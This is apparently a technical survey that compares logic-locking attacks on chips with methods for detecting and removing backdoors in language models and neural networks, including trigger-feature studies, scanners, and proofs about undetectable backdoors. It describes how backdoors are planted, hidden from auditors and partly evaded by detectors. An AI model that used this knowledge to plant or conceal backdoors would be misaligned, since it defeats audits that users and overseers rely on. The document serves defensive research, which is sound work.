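The middle of the 8-billion-parameter model contained near-perfect detectors of the trigger in all three places examined, but most of them had little effect on the model's output. One feature in the output of an attention layer had an F1 of 1.0, yet removing the selected features there had no effect, and activating one made the model continue at most 1% of clean prompts in French. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, had much larger effects. Removing a set of them reduced French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and activating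 one of them made the model continue 89% of clean prompts in French. For German, removal worked just as well, but activation at that layer produced no German at all, perhaps because the model had seen so little German in training.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. Some of the features could switch the model's output to French or German on more than 90% of clean prompts. But they still needed triggered prompts to identify the relevant features, and a feature that produces French is not suspicious in a bilingual model.

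Gaperon's backdoors seem to use the same parts of the model as ordinary French and German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) listed the ten attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that matter most for processing the trigger, and the ten that matter most for the output language. They report a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, which means that the two lists shared three to six heads. They conclude that the triggers take over existing circuits rather than forming new ones.

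Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, are more optimistic about controlling backdoors. They ran a clean model and a backdoored version of it on the same triggered prompts, and measured the average change in each feature:

Δᵢ = average of [zᵢ(backdoored) − zᵢ(clean)],

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, five features were among the ten that changed most in at least two of three different backdoors. The researchers then tried these five on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a backdoor that misjudges the tone of reviews by 96%, and amplifying another brought out the same behavior on 89% of clean prompts. In a password-locked model, which was one of the three used to choose the features, amplifying a feature made the model comply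 every time without the password.

No single feature controlled every backdoor. The one that achieved the 96% reduction had almost no effect on another backdoor, and the largest reduction for a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly was 42%. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a defection probe similar to Anthropic's. Adding its direction to the activations produced the hidden behavior on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, but subtracting it reduced three of the six backdoors by 4% or less.

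These results are useful to an auditor because amplifying features chosen from known backdoors sometimes brought out the behavior of other backdoors without their triggers. The auditor would still have to check that amplifying the same features in a clean model doesn't produce equally strange behavior.

### Near misses and structural traces

The table compares what these methods require with what two attacks on locked circuits require.

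| Method | What the searcher starts with | What the searcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| SAT attack on a circuit | Netlist and a working chip | A key proved to work on every input |
| FALL attack on a circuit | Netlist and the locking method | Usually the exact key |
| Defection probe | Weights | A score for each prompt |
| Memory scanner | Weights and tests for likely behaviors | A verdict on the model, and often a working trigger |
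| Activation matching | Weights, a clean relative and varied prompts | A ranking of prompts |
| Search from a known response | Weights, labeled features and the response | Clues to the trigger |
| Shared backdoor features | Weights, a clean version and prompts with known triggers | Features that detect backdoors and partly control them |

Microsoft's scanner most closely resembles attacks that read a key from a netlist. The designer of a TTLock circuit builds the secret pattern into the gates, and someone who trains a model on many copies of a trigger stores it in the weights. In both cases, the searcher recovers the secret from the design without first seeing the protected behavior. A SAT solver can prove that a gate recognizes a particular pattern, but the scanner can only test its candidate triggers on a few prompts.

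The term "near miss" covers two different effects. One is that an inexact trigger sometimes activates the backdoor, as fragments did in the experiments of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. An auditor can observe this effect from the outputs alone, so it isn't a structural trace. SARLock doesn't have this weakness, because an input that differs from the wrong key by even one bit still gives the correct output.

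An attacker can try to remove this weakness by training the model to behave normally on near misses. When researchers did this with the Harry Potter backdoor, near misses got normal answers but still changed the activations. Those changes are closer to a structural trace. A circuit that recognizes the pattern 101 might use one gate to check the first two bits and another to combine the result with the third. The input 100 turns on the first gate but not the second, so the partial match is visible on the internal wires but not in the output. The two halves of the federal-government trigger showed up similarly.

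But the gate is in the netlist whether or not anyone tries the right input, whereas the change in activations appears only if the auditor happens to try a prompt close to the trigger. An auditor could plausibly do so when the trigger has a meaning, such as a love of Harry Potter. An arbitrary string has no prompts close to it in meaning, and according to the study that introduced activation matching, the method is unlikely to find such a trigger. If the backdoor also reuses the model's ordinary components, as in Gaperon, it may have no separate block to isolate, unlike SFLL.

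### Whether a clean model can serve as an oracle

A clean reference model is similar to the trusted design that chip testers use to look for defects. Comparing a suspect model with it can show that the two differ, but not what the trigger is. The reference model can't replace an activated chip, because it shows only the normal behavior, which the auditor can already see in the suspect.

It is also a much less exact standard. A single disagreement with a working chip rules out a key, but two language models disagree slightly on almost every input, so the auditor first has to train the reference model to imitate the suspect model. Even then, a large difference may not indicate a trigger, as with the string "13427".

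The auditor also has to supply the prompts, whereas a SAT solver finds distinguishing inputs itself. A better reference model would not solve this, since even the exact original does not help against the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

Finally, the auditor has to trust that the reference is clean. The Gaperon backdoors entered during the models' original training, so a later version built on the same base could contain them too. If the suspect and the reference share a backdoor, they may well respond to the trigger in the same way, and comparing them would not expose the backdoor.

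## What it means for a locked circuit to be secure

Researchers test trigger detectors mostly on backdoors that they planted themselves. Designers long judged locks in a similar way, by running known attacks and reporting which ones failed. SFLL passed such tests before attackers read its key from the netlist. After several such failures, some researchers turned to cryptography, which defines security through a game whose rules specify what the attacker receives, what the attacker may do and what counts as winning. A proof then covers every attacker who follows those rules, including those who use methods not yet invented.

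### Why resisting the SAT attack is not enough

SAT attack resilience, proposed with SFLL, was one of the first formal definitions of security for a locked circuit. A lock meets it if an attacker who runs the SAT attack with q queries recovers a correct circuit with probability at most q/2^λ, where λ is the claimed number of bits of security.

Beerel and colleagues object that nobody has defined "an attacker who runs the SAT attack". If the phrase covers any efficient program that can also call a perfect SAT solver, the attacker is stronger than the ones cryptographers usually consider. If it covers only a weaker class of programs, the definition may leave out attacks that work in practice. FALL is a borderline case because it uses a SAT solver to check guesses taken from the netlist, not to choose queries.

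Without the restriction on attackers, no lock can satisfy the definition. An attacker could ignore the locked netlist and always output an eight-bit adder. This attacker fails on almost every circuit but always succeeds when the locked circuit is an eight-bit adder. The definition has to hold for every attacker and every circuit, so this one case violates it, however good the lock is. Beerel and colleagues conclude that the definition needs a random choice made after the attacker's method is fixed. Chhotaray and Shrimpton's definition does this by drawing the circuit at random from a known class.

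Di Crescenzo and colleagues' "lock security" has the opposite flaw, since every lock satisfies it. It compares the attacker with a rival who never sees the locked netlist, but it allows a different rival for each circuit. The rival can therefore have the right circuit built in, so even a "lock" that leaves the original design unchanged meets the definition.

Simple measurements such as output corruption can also mislead. Masserova, Garg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logic Locking - Connecting Theory and Practice* that a designer can maximize corruption by inverting every output, but this leaves the whole design readable. They accept that a lock must resist the SAT attack, but they don't accept that this is sufficient.

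Later designers often used two definitions of security, which Patnaik and colleagues set out side by side. One limits what an attacker can learn by querying a chip, and the other limits what they can learn by analyzing the netlist. Patnaik and colleagues' own attack used both the chip and the netlist.

### Keeping the function secret

*In Praise of Exact-Functional-Secrecy in Circuit Locking* (Shamsi and Jin) defines security by whether an attacker can recover the circuit's function, even without finding the key. A challenger locks a circuit C and gives the locked version to the attacker, who may query a working chip up to q times and must then output a circuit. Under exact functional secrecy, the attacker wins only if the output circuit agrees with C on every input. Under approximate functional secrecy, the attacker also wins if the output circuit differs from C on at most a fraction ε of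 inputs.

The lock is secure if no attacker with a limited running time does noticeably better than someone who makes the same number of queries and guesses the other outputs at random.

Approximate secrecy is the stronger requirement because the attacker must not obtain even a rough copy of the circuit, and it is often unattainable. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest. An attacker who makes a few queries and sees only 0s can submit a circuit that always outputs 0, which is right 99.9999% of the time, without looking at the netlist. Shamsi and colleagues proved a similar limit for large classes of circuits. Exact secrecy is attainable, but an attacker can still end up with a chip that almost never fails.

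Shamsi and Jin also contrast point functions, which take many easy queries to break, with strong ciphers. Each answer from a cipher rules out about half the remaining keys, so a number of queries proportional to the key's length is enough to determine the key, but the resulting equations are hard to solve. Judging security only by the number of queries can therefore make a strong cipher look weak, and judging it only by the solver's time per query can do the same to SARLock, which uses a point function.

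### Revealing nothing beyond the stated leakage

A foundry may want only one clever component of a circuit, or the answer to a single question about the design. Beerel and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if the attacker learns anything that the designer has not agreed to reveal.

The leakage is the information about the original circuit that the designer agrees to reveal. It might be only the number of gates, or it might include the pattern of wiring between them. Some leakage is unavoidable, because a foundry can count the gates in the locked netlist and knows that the original has no more than that. A lock that leaks more may be cheaper to build and still acceptable, provided the designer states exactly what it leaks.

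Beerel and colleagues define two games. Simulation-secure logic locking (SIM-LL) compares two players. The attacker A receives the locked circuit L, the leakage ℓ and a limited number of queries to a working chip, and answers some yes-or-no question about the circuit. The simulator S receives the leakage and the chip, but not L. It may also run A's program as a subroutine. The lock is secure if a single simulator can match every attacker on every circuit:

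| Pr[A answers yes, given L, ℓ and the chip] − Pr[S answers yes, given ℓ and the chip] | ≤ δ.

If S does as well as A without seeing L, then A learned nothing from L that it could not have learned from the chip and the leakage. Masserova and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same definition.

In the other game, indistinguishable logic locking (IND-LL), the attacker knows two circuits, C₀ and C₁, with the same leakage. A challenger chooses one by a coin flip, locks it and gives the result to the attacker, who has to say which circuit it was. The lock is secure if the attacker is right with probability at most ½ + δ. The attacker has no working chip to query, because one query on an input where the two circuits differ would reveal which one was locked.

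| Definition | What the attacker receives | How the attacker wins | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact functional secrecy | Locked circuit and queries to a chip | Outputs a circuit that is right on every input | Random guesses for all unqueried outputs |
| Approximate functional secrecy | The same | Outputs a circuit that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs | The same |
| SIM-LL | Locked circuit, leakage and queries to a chip | Answers a yes-or-no question in a way the simulator can't match | A simulator without the locked circuit |
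| IND-LL | Two known circuits and a locked version of one | Says which one it is | A coin flip |

*Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* gives an earlier definition with a similar aim. It requires that every function that a key can select be as likely to have produced the locked netlist as the real function.

### Why IND-LL is the strongest

Beerel and colleagues prove that IND-LL is stronger than SIM-LL, and that SIM-LL is stronger than their own version of functional secrecy, which compares the attacker with a simulator instead of a random guesser.

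A lock that meets IND-LL also meets SIM-LL. The simulator picks any circuit C′ with the right leakage, locks it, and gives the result to the attacker's program in place of L. The simulator passes the program's queries to the real chip. If the program behaved differently on this substitute, it could tell locked versions of C and C′ apart, which IND-LL rules out.

The reverse is false, since a lock can meet SIM-LL without meeting IND-LL. If a lock meets SIM-LL, it still does after we write the original circuit's output for the all-zeros input into the netlist, because the simulator can get that output with one query. But in the IND-LL game, if the two circuits differ on the all-zeros input, an attacker can read that output from the netlist and tell which circuit the challenger locked.

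SIM-LL implies functional secrecy because an attacker who can output a whole circuit can also output any single bit of its description. The simulator reproduces those bits one at a time and assembles them. It fixes the attacker's random choices beforehand so that all the bits describe the same circuit.

A lock can satisfy functional secrecy without satisfying SIM-LL. This matters in practice because designers usually lock only a sensitive part of a chip and leave the surrounding circuit public. Suppose the sensitive part consists of two independent halves, and the lock hides one and leaves the other readable. Nobody can reconstruct the entire part, so functional secrecy holds. But if the public circuit ignores the outputs of the hidden half, a thief can reproduce the whole chip's behavior without them. Beerel and colleagues prove that locks meeting SIM-LL or IND-LL keep their protection inside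 any public circuit, while the earlier definitions they examined don't guarantee this.

Like best-possible approximation resilience, IND-LL guarantees only that the netlist doesn't help an attacker, so it can't protect a circuit that is easy to learn from queries.

### Universal circuits and their price

One construction meets IND-LL perfectly. A universal circuit can compute any function that some circuit of a given size can compute, and it takes a description of the chosen circuit as an extra input:

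U(C, X) = C(X) for every circuit C of that size and every input X.

The designer sends U to the foundry and uses the description of C as the key. The foundry sees the same netlist for every C of a given size, so the netlist reveals only that size. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can do no better than chance at distinguishing two circuits of the same size.

Masserova and colleagues explain how to build a universal circuit using a method Valiant published in 1976. The circuit contains programmable gates, each of which can act as any of the 16 possible two-input gates, and a network of switches that can connect them in any pattern. Simulating a circuit of s gates takes on the order of s log s gates, and Valiant proved that no universal circuit can grow more slowly than that.

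The key is also long. Beerel and colleagues put its length at about n log₂ n bits for a circuit with n gates. For 2²⁰ gates (about a million), that is about 21 million bits, while many published locks use 128-bit keys.

Hardware designers already have something similar, the embedded FPGA, a block of logic whose function and wiring the owner sets after manufacture. Masserova and colleagues cite estimates that an ordinary FPGA is three to four times slower than a dedicated chip and needs about 14 times the power and area. An FPGA also isn't automatically universal, because one with s logic blocks corresponds to a circuit whose size is only proportional to s, which is below Valiant's minimum. Some circuits of size s therefore can't fit on it, and a foundry could rule those out.

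Their own FPGA layout is provably universal, but with the narrowest wiring channels, it would need a million logic blocks for a circuit whose inputs and gates total 1,000. Wider channels reduce that number. Locking only the sensitive part of a chip also reduces it greatly, which is another reason to want a definition of security that holds when the locked part sits inside a public circuit.

A lock that meets IND-LL with a key even slightly shorter than n log₂ n bits has to rely on cryptography. Beerel and colleagues prove that if such a lock exists, then one-way functions exist. There are at least nⁿ circuits with n gates, so a shorter key can't select among all of them. The locked netlist can compute the real circuit but probably not a randomly chosen alternative. Someone with unlimited computing power could check which of the two it can compute, so only the difficulty of that check protects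 the design. Cryptographers assume, but have not proved, that one-way functions exist.

Beerel and colleagues knew of no published lock that used such assumptions, and doubted that any existing lock met IND-LL. The lower bound requires cryptography in the locking procedure, though not necessarily on the chip. Masserova and colleagues describe a way to shorten the key by encrypting the universal circuit's settings with AES, storing the result in the netlist and using the AES key to unlock the chip. This lock needs decryption hardware on the chip. *Locked Circuit Indistinguishability* (2022) instead rebuilds SFLL with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites circuits so that no efficient attacker can tell which of two equivalent circuits of equal size was the original.

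The definitions are harder to apply to an existing lock without such a proof. *Evaluating the Indistinguishability of Logic Locking using K-Cut Enumeration and Boolean Matching* (2026) states that it is still unclear how to evaluate whether a lock is indistinguishable. It also notes that most designers consider only oracle-guided or SAT attacks, although nobody can update a lock after the chip ships.

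### Forty experts and an unbroken lock

A designer who can't prove a lock secure can at least invite other people to attack it. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) begins by reviewing how researchers had tested locks, and finds little consistency. Time limits ranged from 1,000 seconds to 48 hours. The first tests of SFLL used keys of only 11 to 14 bits. The most popular benchmark circuits have at most about 3,000 gates, while components of real chips can have more than 100,000. Researchers also rebuilt one another's locks from incomplete descriptions and chose the settings themselves, so a successful attack might have broken a lock very different from the one its designers intended.

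In 2019 Tan and colleagues ran a contest so that everyone would attack the same circuits. More than 40 experts in 18 teams worked for about three months on circuits that combined XOR key gates with SFLL-rem, the version of SFLL that Almeida and colleagues later attacked. No team found a complete SFLL-rem key, but two teams with access to a working chip found every XOR key bit in the three main circuits, and one of them needed less than a minute for the largest.

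One team without a chip got 23 of its 28 SFLL-rem guesses right on the medium circuit and all 51 wrong on the large one. Inverting those 51 bits would have made them all correct, but the team had no way to know that.

Tan and colleagues put "unbroken" in quotation marks when they described SFLL-rem, and asked whether a lock could ever definitively "graduate" from such a process. The next year, in *Does logic locking work with EDA tools?*, Han, Yasin and Rajendran (2021) broke it with a structural attack that worked whichever design software had processed the circuit. They also proposed a property that would protect a lock from structural attacks. The usual benchmark circuits had this property in only a few cases, and in those cases even brute force could break the lock. The benchmarks were therefore poor evidence about whether a lock could be secure.

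The contest also defined success as recovering key bits, but a thief might be satisfied with an approximate key. A separate team put small circuits locked with SFLL-rem into a simulated processor and found approximate keys under which a variety of programs still ran correctly.

*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes two ongoing contests that give out locked designs for independent attack, the CSAW Logic Locking Conquest and HeLLO: CTF. Using outside attackers removes the designers' bias in choosing attacks and settings, but the tests are still limited by the outsiders' time and ideas.

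### SCONE and its extra inputs

Han and Rajendran later helped design SCONE, a lock in the SFLL family published in 2025. SCONE takes a circuit with n inputs and adds m more, each the XOR of some of the originals. Its designers argued that a brute-force attacker would have to search 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ combinations instead of 2ⁿ. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* that this argument is wrong. Two of them had helped design SFLL-rem, which Han and Rajendran had broken.

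The error is easy to see in a small case. Suppose the original inputs are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the lock adds

e₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and e₂ = x₂ XOR x₃.

Five bits allow 32 combinations, but x₁, x₂ and x₃ determine the other two, so only eight can occur in normal use. However many inputs the designer adds this way, the number of valid combinations stays at 2ⁿ.

In one version of SCONE, the logic that computes the extra inputs is part of the netlist. Saha and colleagues find the wires that might carry those inputs, evaluate them on n independent input patterns, and solve linear equations to get the exact formulas. This worked on all 40 locked benchmark circuits, though the largest took about six hours. On an ARM Cortex-M0 processor, it recovered 400 extra inputs in under four minutes. The attack removed a layer of protection and refuted the argument for it, but they do not report recovering the keys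 needed to unlock the chip.

The other version keeps the formulas out of the netlist. For this version, Saha and colleagues claim only that valid inputs occupy a smaller space than the designers assumed. Confirming this required samples of valid inputs, which become rare among random inputs as m grows. In six of 16 settings, a million random inputs did not include enough valid ones. The experiment also used the secret formulas to identify the valid samples, so it doesn't show that an attacker could do the same without them.

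Saha and colleagues propose a repair that adds an AND term to each formula, so that linear equations no longer describe it. On 14 circuits, their own attack and the attacks SCONE's designers had considered all failed against the repair, though they acknowledge that this isn't a complete proof. The repair makes the formulas harder to recover but leaves the original error in place. The extra inputs still depend entirely on the old ones, so there are still only 2ⁿ valid combinations to search.

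### What a clean audit should state

These papers don't cover audits of neural networks, but an auditor who reports finding no backdoor makes the same kind of claim as a designer who reports that a lock withstood the SAT attack. Both report only that one method failed. To make a stronger claim, the auditor has to specify the adversary, the auditor's access and the probability of failure.

The adversary here is whoever might have planted the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, so a clean result is weak evidence against a backdoor triggered by a tone of voice or a political context. An adversary who knows the method could also train against activation matching to push the revealing prompts down the list, but this would make the backdoor less reliable.

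Access covers whether the auditor had the weights, a clean relative of the model, or only a chat window, and how many prompts they tried. It should also cover the setting, because a lock that is secure on its own can fail inside a larger circuit. Similarly, a model that behaves well in a chat window may encounter its trigger only when it runs as an agent with tools and memory.

The probability of failure has to include both missed backdoors and false alarms. An auditor who calls every model clean is right about every clean model, just as the attacker who always outputs an adder is right about every adder. The test therefore has to use a random mix of clean and backdoored models, chosen after the auditor has settled on a method. Proofs about backdoor detection use a game of this kind.

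Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 models with fixed-sentence backdoors, or about 12%. Even if those 41 were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 26%. We can't use this result to estimate how often the scanner would miss a backdoor designed to evade it.

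## Proofs about when backdoors can and cannot be detected

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can be designed so that no practical method can find them. Later papers study what a defender can sometimes do instead, such as recognize a trigger when it arrives or remove a backdoor without finding it.

### What "undetectable" means

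Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure, Train, with a dishonest one, Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change an input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. An examiner A receives a classifier from one of the two procedures. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

| Pr[A answers yes, given a classifier from Backdoor] − Pr[A answers yes, given a classifier from Train] |

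is negligible. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows only polynomially with a security parameter n. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other polynomial in n. Because the standard of comparison is a particular honest procedure, a backdoor can be undetectable for one kind of training and obvious for another.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient examiner who can only query the classifier can detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure can be given such a backdoor if one-way functions exist. Their proof uses the signature-based backdoor from the bank example. Someone who reads the weights may notice that the network checks signatures, because the proof covers only examiners who query the classifier. But that person would still have to break the signature scheme to find an input that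 activates the backdoor. An auditor might therefore show that the supplier planted a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. However, an auditor who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the training had no effect.

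A backdoor is white-box undetectable if it also escapes efficient examiners who have the full weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights:

- For networks that use random Fourier features, which pass random combinations of the inputs through a cosine, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.
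- For random ReLU networks, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few variables in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

In both cases the supplier runs the agreed training procedure on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who demands proof that the supplier followed the procedure would still have to check where the random numbers came from.

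A backdoor can be hidden without being powerful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, on the Fourier-feature networks, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (small input changes that cause wrong answers) than the key provides.

### What an observer learns from triggered inputs

A bank that keeps records of its loan applications may eventually find one that was altered to trigger the backdoor. If the backdoor is non-replicable, the bank can't use that application to create others that trigger it.

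The definition compares two people who don't have the key. Both have the classifier, but only one can request triggered versions of polynomially many inputs of their choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if the person who has seen triggered inputs is at most negligibly more likely than the other to produce a new one. The definition has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers also have adversarial examples, which people can sometimes find without help.

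The signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, because seeing valid signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one. The bank could still replay the doctored application as evidence. The random-feature backdoors are replicable, because anyone who sees one input both with and without its trigger can activate the backdoor on every other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues achieve both under the strong condition that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Developers might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

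The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes equivalent programs look alike. If such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, any training procedure followed by obfuscation has a backdoor with both properties. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by also assuming a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

If honest developers don't obfuscate their networks, an auditor can spot an obfuscated one and refuse it. The computation required is another obstacle. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues write that indistinguishability obfuscation remains impractical.

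### Examiners with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that some backdoors are nearly undetectable even for an examiner with unlimited computing power. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses n inputs into a much smaller number m, using random weights that training never changes.
- In the remaining layers, small changes can't have very large effects, and large changes can't have very small ones.
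- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Here, someone with the key can turn any input into a different one that produces almost the same output, which could make a recognition system confuse two things it should tell apart. If standard lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly that close.

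The examiner's advantage, the difference in the definition above, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million inputs (n) to 100 numbers (m), this is 0.01. When clean and backdoored networks are equally likely, the examiner would then tell which one they have at most about 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test achieves roughly this advantage, so it is small but not negligible. In their own demonstration, the first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. The guarantee means little at that size, and they leave a precise estimate to future work.

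Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with unusually close outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. An examiner with unlimited time could find such pairs in both clean and backdoored networks. The main difference is that the dishonest trainer already knows how to produce them, and an examiner can learn almost nothing from the weights about what the trainer knows.

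| Result | Training | What the examiner has | Assumption | Can an observer make new triggered inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Queries | One-way functions | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One random hidden layer | Weights and data | Hard lattice problems | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One random hidden layer | Weights and data | Hard sparse PCA | Yes |
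| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, then obfuscation | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep network with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it | Yes |

### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognize the trigger when the model receives it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game involving a known class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

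1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

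The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The trigger must be random and chosen after f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an original function that already has an exception at the trigger, then remove that exception to make the "backdoored" version. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knows the trigger x* in advance, they can choose the f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender sees a function with one random exception and an input that is almost certainly unrelated to it, so the defender can only guess.

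The same class is easy to defend when the steps are in the right order and inputs are uniformly random. The attacker first chooses an f that outputs 0 everywhere except at some input a, and then the trigger is drawn at random. The trigger is almost certainly not a, so f outputs 0 on it and f* must output 1. The defender can therefore reject any input on which the function outputs 1 and will almost never be wrong.

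### Relearning the function and taking a vote

When computing power is unlimited, how well a defender can do depends mainly on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the VC dimension is 1, because a single input can get either output but no function outputs 1 on two inputs.

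Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ(VC × ε) stands for VC × ε up to constant factors. The 1/2 is what the defender gets by guessing. Defense is therefore reliable when the backdoor changes far fewer than one input in VC.

The defender relearns the function. The defender uses the suspect function to label a random sample of inputs, then has a learning algorithm predict the output for the input in question from that sample alone. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

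Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs. The backdoor changes the answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs, so a sample has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no affected inputs. A learner trained on such a sample gets no information about the backdoor and tends to predict f's output. The constants in the proof imply that the strategy fails with probability at most about 15 × VC × ε. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the answer on one input in a billion, this bound is 0.0015%, but each sample needs about 200 million inputs.

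The formula also limits what any defender can do. The class allows every pattern of answers on some set of inputs as large as the VC dimension. If the attacker picks one of these patterns at random and then flips the answer on the trigger, the result is also a random pattern, so the defender learns nothing from it. This attack requires ε to be at least 1/VC. For smaller values, a similar attack works only some of the time.

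Approximate attacks on locks miss rare exceptions in the same way, but the defender here depends on missing them.

### What an efficient defender can do

The prediction method behind the formula takes exponential time, but if the class has an efficient PAC learning algorithm, the defender can use that algorithm in the vote instead. Christiano and colleagues use this substitution to prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is small enough.

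A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least when programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues build a class that is impossible to learn efficiently but trivial to defend. Its functions differ from one another on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function f* close enough to the original f. They have not found a natural class with this property.

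Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defense is impossible for general circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can change a polynomial-size circuit's answer on just one of its 2ⁿ inputs, and no efficient defender who receives that input can do noticeably better than guessing at whether the circuit was changed. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial and the fraction of inputs changed, ε, is 1/2ⁿ.

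Decision trees allow a defense that is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching left or right, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender runs the tree once on the given input and rejects that input if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

To see why this works, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change the output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. A leaf at depth k fixes k bits of the input. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and another in the backdoored tree, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. At most one input in 2⁴⁰ can do so, which means the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 40, and at least one leaf must be 20 or more deep. In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰,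 or about 0.1%, so the deep leaf is almost always in the backdoored tree.

This defense resembles the skew attack on Anti-SAT, which looks for a signal that is almost always 0. Christiano and colleagues show that looking for rare events inside a Boolean formula can fail. Writing ab for a AND b, their example with four inputs compares

f = x₄x₃ and f* = ((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃.

The two formulas differ only on the input 1110. Longer versions also differ on a single input, but every gate in f* receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so no combination is rare. The defender can expose the exception by rewriting f* as x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃, because in the longer versions the first term is almost always 0.

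### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to get correct answers from a suspect model without determining whether the model has a backdoor or the input triggers it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the results. All three calls are right at once at least 55% of the time, so the most common answer over many choices of u is almost certainly correct.

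Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models for tasks whose true labels are close to a linear function of n numbers. The attacker may choose an input x* and corrupt the model's answers there and at all nearby inputs. The defender draws a random line through x* and picks two other points on it, each of which looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most inputs, so its answers at those two points are probably good. The defender fits a straight line to the two answers and extends it to x* to estimate the label there, then repeats the process and takes the median of the estimates.

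The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labeled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. However, the method magnifies small errors. With 100 input numbers, the defender can guarantee an answer within 1 only if the model is accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs. A similar method works for polynomials of degree d by querying d + 1 points on the line, but it magnifies errors much more.

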